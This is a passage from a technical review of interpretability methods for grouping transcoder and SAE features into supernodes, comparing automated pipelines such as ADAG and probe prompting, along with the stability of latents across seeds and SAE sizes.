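Ameisen and colleagues, who developed supernodes, call grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and the manual step "labor-intensive". They introduced grouping partly to cope with feature splitting, and say it probably loses information. They did not try to measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge from the published graphs. They also suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" cover features with different, specialised roles at different depths of the model.

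Lindsey and colleagues likewise describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases in their paper come from that quarter. The fraction reflects every weakness of the method, including error nodes and missing attention circuits, so it doesn't measure how often grouping itself fails.

An experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt, according to a Neuronpedia podcast estimate cited in the post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025. Annotating all of them at that pace would take about 14,000 hours. Hanna and colleagues call the creation of supernodes "highly manual" and suggest that it may have to become more scalable before researchers can combine the graphs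 of many prompts to explain how a model performs a whole task.

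## Can supernodes be formed automatically?

A program that groups features automatically needs a rule for when two features have the same role, while analysts who make supernodes by hand can leave that rule unstated. Three pipelines published in 2026 use explicit rules. ADAG groups the model's own neurons when they depend on the same words in the prompt and affect the same candidate answers. The other two pipelines group transcoder features. One uses a language model to sort written descriptions of the features, and the other, probe prompting, groups features that point to the same word across several specially written prompts.

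### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that the example texts and promoted words analysts use to label features are too local as evidence, because a neuron may depend on words far back in the text or affect a word much later. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activity well only in the first three layers. The layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the next word was active on an earlier token more than half the time.

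ADAG traces a graph from the five most likely next words and keeps the neurons that contribute most to them. Each neuron then gets two lists of numbers for each prompt, its attribution profile. For a neuron with activation m, they are

input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to word j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i and yⱼ is the logit of candidate word j. The derivatives measure how quickly one quantity changes with another. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.3, the neuron contributes 0.6 to that logit. For each prompt, ADAG treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so it can trace contributions back through the network as simple sums.

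To compare two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions, A, and of their output contributions, C. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2AC / (A + C)

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. If C is negative, s is zero however high A is, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions count as unrelated. The final similarity is the average of s over all prompts whose graphs contain both neurons.

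ADAG then uses spectral clustering to divide the neurons into k groups, with k chosen by hand by the researchers. It computes L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and k-means clusters the neurons by these coordinates.

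### What makes an automatic supernode good?

Earlier work offered no numerical standard for supernodes, so Arora and colleagues set three criteria. Members of a cluster should have similar profiles, no cluster should be much larger than the others, and members of a cluster should not have opposite effects on the output.

They use the silhouette score to measure how similar the members of a cluster are. For each neuron, let a be its average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over neurons. It is 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and 0 when neurons are as close to another cluster as to their own. They measure balance by dividing the standard deviation of cluster sizes by the mean size. To measure opposite effects, they count the pairs of neurons in the same cluster whose contributions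 have opposite signs for every candidate word.

The table gives the results for questions about state capitals, with 16 and then 64 clusters. Higher is better for the silhouette, and lower is better for the other two measures. The unnormalised versions of spectral clustering do not correct for each neuron's total similarity.

| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
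| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalised | 0.07, 0.19 | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.1%, 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, normalised | −0.10, 0.14 | 0.25, 0.40 | 1.3%, 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 0.09, 0.20 | 1.91, 3.05 | 1.3%, 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 0.09, 0.27 | 1.79, 2.04 | 0.5%, 5.2% |
| k-means on the joined profiles | −0.06, 0.02 | 2.97, 4.16 | 14.4%, 10.3% |
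| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | −0.08, −0.05 | 3.28, 5.18 | 14.6%, 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined profiles | −0.17, −0.18 | 3.81, 7.12 | 20.2%, 22.5% |

ADAG clearly beats the standard methods in the last three rows, but a silhouette of 0.07 or 0.19 is low. If every neuron scored 0.19, each would be only 19% closer to its own cluster than to the next one, so many neurons must lie near a border. Another version reaches 0.27 with 64 clusters, but Arora and colleagues prefer their own version because it does better on balance and opposite effects. Someone who cared less about balance could reasonably choose the other version, since real roles need not be equally common and hand-made supernodes also vary in size.

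The low rate of opposite pairs follows partly from the method, since such pairs have a similarity of zero on any prompt where their effects are opposite. The count also excludes pairs whose effects are opposite on four candidate words but agree on the fifth. Still, ADAG at least includes a check for the cancellation that can make an arrow between hand-made supernodes misleading.

### Two steps that look like one

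A more basic weakness of attribution profiles is that successive steps in a chain can have nearly the same profile. Suppose the word "Dallas" activates a Dallas neuron, which activates a Texas neuron, which promotes "Austin". Both neurons trace back to "Dallas" and lead to "Austin", so if nothing else feeds into the chain, their similarity is 1. The edge from one neuron to the other shows that they are different steps, but ADAG does not use edges for clustering.

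This may have happened in the paper's own test. Arora and colleagues ran ADAG on all the capitals questions with 64 clusters. The hand-made graph for the Texas question has separate supernodes for "Dallas" and "Texas", whereas ADAG has a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas". None of the 25 clusters published for this question is labelled "Texas" alone. Judging by the labels, one cluster contains the step from city to state that made the example famous.

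The clusters still have sensible effects. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the neurons in the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Turning off a cluster for the first word of capital cities made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Turning off a cluster labelled as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. For 22 of the 25 clusters, turning off the cluster left "Austin" above 94%. Arora and colleagues also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that influence whether the model gives harmful medical advice.

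ADAG labels each group by having language models propose descriptions of its inputs and outputs. Other language models then predict the group's profile from each description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles. The researchers compared these labels with an expert's on eight hand-made supernodes from the Texas graph. For inputs, the average score was 0.779 for the expert's descriptions and 0.774 for the automatic ones. For outputs, it was 0.648 for the expert's and 0.812 for the automatic ones.

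This comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because the pipeline generated 20 for each supernode and kept the one with the best score. The comparison also holds the groups fixed, so it tests the labels and not the clustering. The short summaries of these descriptions can also vary. What appears to be the same cluster is called "western state capitals" in one of the paper's lists and "Montana capitals" in another.

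### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried what they considered the simplest approach, which is to describe every feature in words and ask a language model to sort the descriptions. They used transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and had GPT-5 mini do both jobs. It described each feature from five texts that activate it and from the words it most promotes and suppresses. The grouping then had three phases:

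1. GPT-5 mini read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, named a set of supernodes, and assigned features to them or left them ungrouped.
2. It received the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigned each to an existing supernode, a new one (which the instructions said should be rare), or none.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent supernodes, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

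In every phase it also received the original prompt and the model's three most likely next words, but not the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them.

The instructions cover many decisions that an analyst would otherwise make. GPT-5 mini must keep features that promote a word ("say Texas") separate from features that represent it ("Texas"), limit names to five words, and use whatever level of detail best explains the prompt and the answer. It must also leave features for grammar and sentence structure ungrouped. One part of the instructions allows an exception when the prompt is about grammar, but another forbids such groups "under any circumstances".

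That rule could remove the mechanism an analyst wants to see. Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 prompts, at least three of which test subject-verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, the model has to continue with "are" because the subject is plural. A supernode for plural subjects would describe sentence structure, but it could be the most important one in the graph.

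### Comparing the annotator with people

Hanna and colleagues had published graphs for those 15 prompts, with supernodes made by hand. Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each supernode, handmade or automatic, by summarising its members' descriptions. A judge then used the supernode's description in two tasks. In feature detection, the judge picked which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the supernode. In text detection, it picked which five of ten texts activated members of the supernode. The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

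| Supernodes | Features per supernode | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | not reported | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' large lead in feature detection is partly circular. GPT-5 mini formed these groups by sorting descriptions, and the test measures whether a judge can sort the same descriptions back into them. People could also use the activating texts and the edges, so they might group features whose descriptions have little in common, as Ameisen and colleagues did in their Michael Jordan supernode.

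The random groups show another leak. Their members have no reason to belong together, but the judge picked the right member 22.1% of the time, more than twice the rate expected from guessing. The supernode's description summarises its members' descriptions, including that of the member the judge has to find. Writing the summary without that member would remove this advantage.

Giving GPT-5 mini every feature in the graph instead of only the top 100 raised feature detection from about 82% to 93.4%, probably in part because the wrong options became easier to rule out. When the model receives only the top 100, the ungrouped features can include relevant ones it never received, whereas with the whole graph they are all features it classified as irrelevant.

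Text detection is a better test because it uses the original texts. By this measure, the automatic supernodes are about as coherent as the human ones. The human supernodes scored higher than the automatic ones made from all features by 0.6 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and by 1.1 points with Claude Haiku 4.5. But groups that share a topic tend to score well on text detection, and omitting a group that matters does not lower a pipeline's score.

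### Finding the state between the city and the capital

In a more demanding test, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts in the style of the Dallas example, 50 about US states and 50 about other countries. The annotator produced a supernode for the unmentioned state or country for 97 of the prompts. For two of the other three, the graph contained a relevant feature that the annotator had left ungrouped, and for the third, the graph contained no relevant feature.

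GPT-5 mini learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, and it also received the prompt and the likely answer. This information could have biased it towards a Texas supernode independently of the feature descriptions. Its instructions are to take names from the descriptions, but also to preserve intermediate reasoning steps, and they include neighbouring states as an example of related groups worth keeping. Giving GPT-5 mini the Dallas prompt with feature descriptions from an unrelated graph would show how often it forms a Texas supernode that the descriptions don't support.

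Interventions provide some independent support. Setting the features in these supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the features' strengths raised it, both on prompts Gemma had answered correctly and on prompts it had answered wrongly. The supernodes therefore contain features that matter for the answer, whatever led GPT-5 mini to group them.

On the same 100 prompts, the annotator grouped 60% of the transcoder features but only 22% of the neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont supernode among the transcoder features but none among the neurons. By contrast, ADAG's spectral clustering assigns every neuron to a cluster, so some clusters may include neurons with no clear role.

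### High scores without a mechanism

Tests on arithmetic showed the limits of the annotator's scores. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their annotator on about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. Of these names, 65% referred to something on the surface of the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to producing a number. Only 12 referred to any arithmetic mechanism.

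Yet on 20 of these graphs, feature detection scored 87% and text detection scored 70%. The groups were easy to recognise but did not explain how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

The descriptions are probably part of the problem. Five ordinary texts may make a feature for particular sums look like one for digits in general, and the annotator did not have the complete set of sums that Ameisen and colleagues used to test their features. Gemma's transcoders may also separate the two routes less clearly than Claude's did, in which case no way of sorting their features would recover the routes.

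The annotator is cheap enough to use for exploration. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. At the higher price, annotating 7,000 of Neuronpedia's user-made graphs would cost about $4,200, while doing it by hand would take thousands of hours.

Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 select ten for them to read, and found two of those interesting. In one, the prompt described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes for rivers although the prompt did not mention water, and the model later mentioned the North Fork of the Flathead River. They take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. Intervening on the river features could test that interpretation.

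### Grouping by responses to designed prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also use a language model, but only to write prompts. The model extracts the main concepts from the original prompt and writes four or five probes, which are similar sentences about those concepts. Fixed rules then group the features by where they fire in the probes.

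For example, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "is" in the Dallas prompt and could be mistaken for a feature about that word. In the probes it also fires on "as" and "the", most strongly on "the" just before "capital city". Because the words it fires on vary but "capital" tends to follow, the rules label it "Say (capital)".

The pipeline treats 87 words, such as "is" and "the", as function words and all others as content words. It gives each feature the first role in the table whose conditions the feature meets.

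| Role | Meaning | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Detects one particular word | Strongest on the same word in at least 80% of probes, with no other peak word |
| Say X | Promotes a coming word | Strongest on function words by a margin of at least 50% of its maximum, with at least 90% confidence, in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Active across much of the sentence | Sparsity below 0.45 |
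| Concept | Responds to several related words | In layers 0 to 3, or at least half its peaks on content words, or a function-word margin below 50% |
| Review | Unclear | No other rule applies |

The pipeline names each feature after the content word on which it activates most strongly. For a "Say X" feature, it searches up to seven tokens away for the content word the feature seems to promote. It groups features with the same role and name into a supernode and excludes those whose role or name varies too much between probes.

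These rules are easy to check because anyone can look up which threshold put a feature in its group, but they depend on individual words. In the experiments on books, the pipeline split Huckleberry Finn into a "Finn" supernode with 64 features and an "uckleberry" supernode with 65, following the tokens the model splits his name into. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt, the grouping was incoherent until they added French function words.

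They adjusted the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and then fixed them. Shifting each of four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of features, so few features lie close to a boundary. However, four may not be the natural number of roles. When they clustered the same measurements without the rules, three methods put the best number of groups between 8 and 13.

The groups are also less consistent across prompts in some domains. When the same feature appeared in the graphs for two US states, the pipeline put it in the same supernode 77% of the time. For two books, it did so only 48% of the time, and in another 40% of cases the two supernodes seemed unrelated. Birardi and Paulo suspect that much of that 40% comes from their difficulty matching literary names automatically.

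### Do the groups redirect the model's answer?

Birardi and Paulo tested the supernodes by trying to swap one answer for another. To turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed features from the Indiana graph and amplified the corresponding ones from the Minnesota graph. A swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the new answer or a recognisable part of it. Attention could change during these swaps, unlike in the original Dallas study's interventions. The paper reports 44,596 interventions, while the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.

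Each question has three fields, such as the city, the state and the capital. Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of fields for every pair and searched for a better strength when the default failed. They compared the best result with two controls. The first was the best of three sets of random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer. The second took the features with the most influence in the graph, as many as needed to match the total influence of the labelled set. They also adjusted the strength for both controls.

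| Questions | Pairs | All fields, default strength | Best fixed combination, default strength | Best combination for each pair, strength adjusted | Random features | Matched for influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
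| First names of painters | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For states and books, the supernodes far outperform both controls at producing a chosen new answer. This is stronger evidence than suppressing the original answer would be, because a group has to contain fairly specific information to produce a particular new one. Three random sets at the default strength made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of attempts, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled features.

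The evidence is weaker for the painters. The influence-matched control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. On those pairs, the supernodes succeeded 16.1% of the time, against 7.1% for the control, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The conference abstract claims the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains, which overstates the result for painters.

Some of the other control figures contain errors. For founders, the reported percentages and counts fit 90 pairs, not the stated 132. For states, random sets succeed 4.6% of the time at the default strength in one table, but 0.7% when the best of three sets is counted. Choosing the best set cannot lower a success rate, so the two figures probably use different definitions of success. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap in the first two domains.

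### How much comes from choosing the best attempt?

Choosing among the seven combinations greatly affects the success rates. For US states, the best fixed combination succeeded on 43.6% of pairs. Picking a combination separately for each pair raised this to 69.8%, and adjusting the strength added another three percentage points. The labelled features had seven combinations, whereas the random control had three sets and the influence-matched control had one.

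In an earlier version of one experiment, Birardi and Paulo took the 21, 100 or 200 most influential features in the Dallas graph and tried to change the answers for the 49 other states to "Austin". They succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of states when they used the pipeline's labels to try different combinations of these features, but for 6%, 12% and 2% when they treated each set as a single unlabelled group.

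The researchers regard only the second version as a fair control, because the first borrowed their labels. Comparing the two versions suggests that the labels help by showing which influential features to leave out, but the versions also differ in the number of attempts. Another control suggests that extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the hand-picked features from the Dallas graph and again tried all seven combinations, none of the 49 swaps succeeded. However, those attempts amplified only about three features each, so the result may not apply to sets of 100. Testing random subsets of the same influential features, with seven attempts for each pair, would separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra attempts.

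The pipeline's supernodes for the Dallas graph can also be compared directly with human ones. The pipeline placed 458 of its 1,182 features in eight supernodes, while the public hand-made version has 21 features in five. Completeness, here calculated from the grouped features alone, was 0.83 for the pipeline and 0.70 for the human version. The pipeline's higher score is unsurprising, since it grouped more than 20 times as many features.

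In the swaps to "Austin", the pipeline's supernodes succeeded for 40 of the 49 states and the human-made ones for 38. But the pipeline amplified an average of 96.5 features per attempt, while the human version amplified only 4, typically at half the strength. The person who chose those 4 had evidently found a few features that produce most of the effect. The features to suppress came from the pipeline in both cases, so the comparison tests only the amplified features, and only for one target.

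Some failures show that a supernode's label is misleading. Birardi and Paulo tried to change a question about Windows into one about Oculus by amplifying a supernode that the pipeline had assigned to the company. The model then favoured "Rift", an Oculus product, over the founder's name. The features had a strong effect, but they represented the product more than the company.

### Comparing features by the contexts in which they fire

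*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) defines similarity by the contexts in which features fire. It represents a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, each weighted by its share of the total activation. Joining the model's activation vectors from all layers gives each token a position in a shared space. The distance between two features is the least total effort needed to move the weight of one onto the other, where moving weight farther takes more effort.

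If two features fire on the same two tokens, one with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the other with 0.25 and 0.75, half the weight has to move, so the distance between the features is half the distance between the tokens. Multiplying all of a feature's activations by a constant leaves its weights unchanged, which helps when comparing layers with different scales. The method then groups features into supernodes so that the average distance within each group is small.

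The three authors report that this produces supernodes similar to the public hand-made ones for the Dallas prompt. The distance depends only on where features fire, so two features that fire on the same tokens with the same relative strengths have a distance of zero, even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. The number of groups also has to be chosen separately, because if single-feature groups count as having no internal distance, the objective is lowest when every feature is in its own group.

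### Which decisions remain with people?

None of the four methods requires an analyst to sort the features of each new graph. Instead, people decide how to group features when they design the method.

| Method | What it takes as the same role | Work it removes for each graph | Where people's decisions now lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | Similar dependence on the prompt and similar effects on candidate answers | Comparing, grouping and labelling neurons | Number of clusters, set of prompts, how to combine inputs with outputs, what counts as a good clustering |
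| LLM annotator | Descriptions that express the same idea in the context of the prompt | Reading examples, grouping and naming | Instructions on relevance, grammar and detail, number of features included |
| Probe prompting | The same type of response and the same word across probes | Testing features on other texts, grouping and naming | Instructions for writing probes, list of function words, thresholds, four roles |
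| Semantic optimal transport | Activity in similar contexts | Comparing and grouping features | Shared space, cost of moving weight, number of groups or a cutoff |

An analyst who fixes these choices in advance cannot quietly adjust a group to make one graph look more convincing. Other researchers can also rerun the method with a different threshold or instruction, which is difficult when groups are judged by eye. But a poor choice affects every graph in the same way. If the instructions exclude grammar, for example, a thousand graphs may appear to show that grammar plays little part in the model's answers.

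All four methods have been tried on questions about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which researchers already knew what a good diagram should look like. That makes it hard to tell how much of the methods' success depends on choices suited to such questions. Birardi and Paulo worried about this and tested their rules unchanged on the other three domains, where the results ranged from slightly better than on the state questions to much worse.

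## How much does a grouping depend on the analyst's choices?

The rule is only one of the choices that can change a grouping. The table lists them, with an example of each.

| Choice | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| The SAE and its size | At a similarity threshold of 0.5, seven latents spaced around a circle form one cluster, and four form none |
| The training seed | Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can share fewer than half their latents |
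| The text | Latents for questions and for software co-occur if the text includes programming forums |
| The latents admitted | A filter on firing frequency can remove a third of them before grouping begins |
| The token window | Latents for opening and closing brackets never fire on the same token but fire in the same passages |
| The affinity | A narrow latent and its broad parent score 1 on the overlap coefficient and 0.05 on Jaccard similarity |
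| The threshold or number of groups | Latents from one driving model form one, four or six clusters at three thresholds |
| Whether groups may overlap | Einstein can belong with both the scientists and the Germans in a meta-SAE, but with only one of them in an ordinary clustering |

If each of these eight choices has three reasonable options, an analyst can combine them in 6,561 ways. The best-looking result will look good partly by luck.

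### Three thresholds in a self-driving model

The effect of the threshold is easy to see in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), a study of a driving model. The model plans a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route (straight, left or right). The researchers trained an SAE with 384 latents on the model's last internal vector before it proposes paths, and ran it on 106,360 driving scenes. They kept the 258 latents that fire on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, and linked two latents if their phi coefficient reached a threshold. They treated each connected component with at least three latents as a cluster.

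For each cluster, the last column of the table gives the share of the 50 most strongly activating scenes that have the cluster's most common route.

| Threshold | Clusters | Cluster sizes | Latents in clusters | Top 50 scenes with the same route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 | 238 | 100% |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 | 161 | 100% for every cluster |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 | 128 | 96% to 100% |

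Gagvani and colleagues use a threshold of 0.35 for their main analysis. Two of the resulting clusters respond to driving straight ahead, one at low speed and one at high speed, and the other two respond to left and right turns. At 0.20, 238 of the 258 latents merge into one cluster, which they consider too coarse to interpret. Yet that cluster has a perfect score in the last column, because its top 50 scenes all show driving straight ahead. An analyst therefore can't use the score to choose a threshold.

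The study treats the four main clusters as stable because each keeps between 67% and 85% of its latents when the threshold rises from 0.35 to 0.40. They look less stable when measured by pairs of latents, since only 54% of the 3,558 pairs that share a cluster at 0.35 still do at 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raises the number of pairs that share a cluster to 28,203. The study reports no results for thresholds between 0.20 and 0.35, so it does not show how close the main analysis is to the point where the clusters merge.

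A second clustering method, which looks for densely linked groups and needs no threshold, put 94.3% of the latents in the same groups. This is good evidence that the four groups are not just a result of setting the threshold at 0.35. But both methods used the same scenes and the same SAE, trained with a single seed, so their agreement doesn't show whether different scenes, another SAE or another seed would produce the same groups.

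The clusters also identify the intended route with 98.3% accuracy, though the model receives the route as an input, which makes this less surprising. The accuracies for the three routes imply that the route is straight in roughly 80% to 90% of scenes, so always answering "straight" would be right that often.

### How one weak link joins two groups

An example with four latents shows why lowering the threshold can suddenly merge groups. Suppose phi is 0.60 for latents A and B, 0.60 for C and D, 0.30 for B and C, and 0.05 for every other pair. At a threshold of 0.35, A and B form one group and C and D another. At 0.25, the link between B and C joins all four into one group, even though A and D are almost independent.

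A rule based on averages would keep the two groups apart, because the four correlations between them average 0.11, well below 0.25. The analyst therefore chooses how to compare groups as well as how to compare latents.

Larger clusters have more chances of such a link. In the driving model, the two largest clusters at a threshold of 0.35 have 2,304 pairs of latents between them, and a single pair at or above the threshold would have merged them. There are 9,322 pairs between different clusters across all four, and three links in the right places would join all the clusters into one.

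### Do different seeds give the same latents?

An SAE's random initial weights depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

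Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger SAEs and more active latents per token lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it. Many of the unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so a latent that is easy to interpret may still be absent from another SAE.

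In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models and SAE sizes differ and this study did not compare encoders.

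Stability depended heavily on the type of SAE. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that stability depends strongly on sparsity, with about 64% of latents stable at 64 active per token, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256.

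An analyst with only one SAE can still estimate which latents are likely to recur in other training runs. Six statistics from that one run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. One of the six, a measure of how crowded a latent's neighbourhood is, did almost as well by itself.

A latent that recurs across seeds may still not have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, alongside how many have similar decoder directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

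### Are groups more stable than single latents?

Two SAEs can learn different latents that span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Across seeds, the SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Still, the latents the SAEs learned for those 20 spanned more similar subspaces than expected by chance.

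Researchers found that, in GPT-2, the unstable latents of one SAE span much the same subspace as those of another. But this grouping includes all of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents and has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A random 450-dimensional subspace would already contain 59% of a direction's squared length on average. The result suggests that unstable latents occupy a similar subspace in each SAE, but it does not show that any small cluster of them recurs across SAEs.

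The 0.7 threshold can also hide changes in the latents that tile a circle. Suppose each SAE covers the circle with four evenly spaced latents, but at a different rotation. No latent is then more than 45° from one in the other SAE, and the cosine of 45° is 0.71, so every latent counts as having reappeared. (The latents learned for the artificial plane must therefore have been fewer, unevenly spaced or partly outside it.)

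*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with only 15 latents to classify sentences in a model's reasoning. When the SAE was retrained with five seeds, an average of 93.3% of latents matched between two runs, so coarse units can be very stable. But the comparison with meta-SAEs showed that the latents of a small SAE differ from groups of latents from a large one.

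*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that broad clusters of meaning may be more consistent across seeds than single latents. A direct test would be to cluster each SAE's latents separately, then compare what the clusters contribute to reconstructing the same tokens, which avoids having to match individual latents. Clusters could still change where the subspace did not, as with the circle that either four or seven latents can cover.

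### Which latents persist as an SAE grows?

Research on feature splitting suggests that larger SAEs replace broad latents with narrow ones, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that larger SAEs mostly add to what smaller ones have found. They assume that a model builds every representation from a fixed set of atomic directions, using only a few at a time. They prove that, under further conditions, an SAE with m latents, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error recovers the most common atoms. The guarantee covers any atom whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common.

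They tested the theory on two text embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They called a latent persistent if every larger SAE had a counterpart with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% were persistent for Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

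This does not contradict the results on seeds. The roughly 2,900 persistent latents of a small SAE would make up only about 2% of the latents in the largest SAE. Two large SAEs could share all of them and still differ in most of their other latents.

The measured persistence is also much higher than the theorem guarantees. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as √m. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs recovered many more atoms in simulations. Neither persistence nor agreement between training runs proves that a latent is atomic.

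The theory's most important implication for grouping is that similar decoder directions can be a sign that an SAE has too few latents or allows too few to be active. For example, latents for the prefixes "ab" and "ap" may each include part of the direction for "a", which makes them similar. In a sufficiently large SAE, "a" has its own latent and the similarity disappears. Among latents for such prefixes in the Gemini SAEs, the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per text, so the change may not be due to size alone.

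A grouping based on decoder directions could therefore disappear in a larger SAE even though the network had not changed, while one based on which latents fire together might survive. Peng and colleagues used correlated activations to extract 114,762 parent–child pairs from the largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Their evidence comes from embedding models, and they suggest testing the theory next on the internal activations of language models.

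### Clean firing patterns, mixed effects

*From Isolation to Entanglement* trained SAEs on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, using about 380,000 sentences. The sentences were generated from a grammar, so each one's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area were known. Latents fired for single concepts but affected several. Identifying a concept about as well as possible took at least ten latents, which seems a strong case for grouping them.

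For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, the researchers then selected the latent with the largest estimated effect on it and set that latent to five times its maximum strength. They measured selectivity as

selectivity = |change in the target's log-probability| / sum of |changes in the log-probabilities of other concepts' values|

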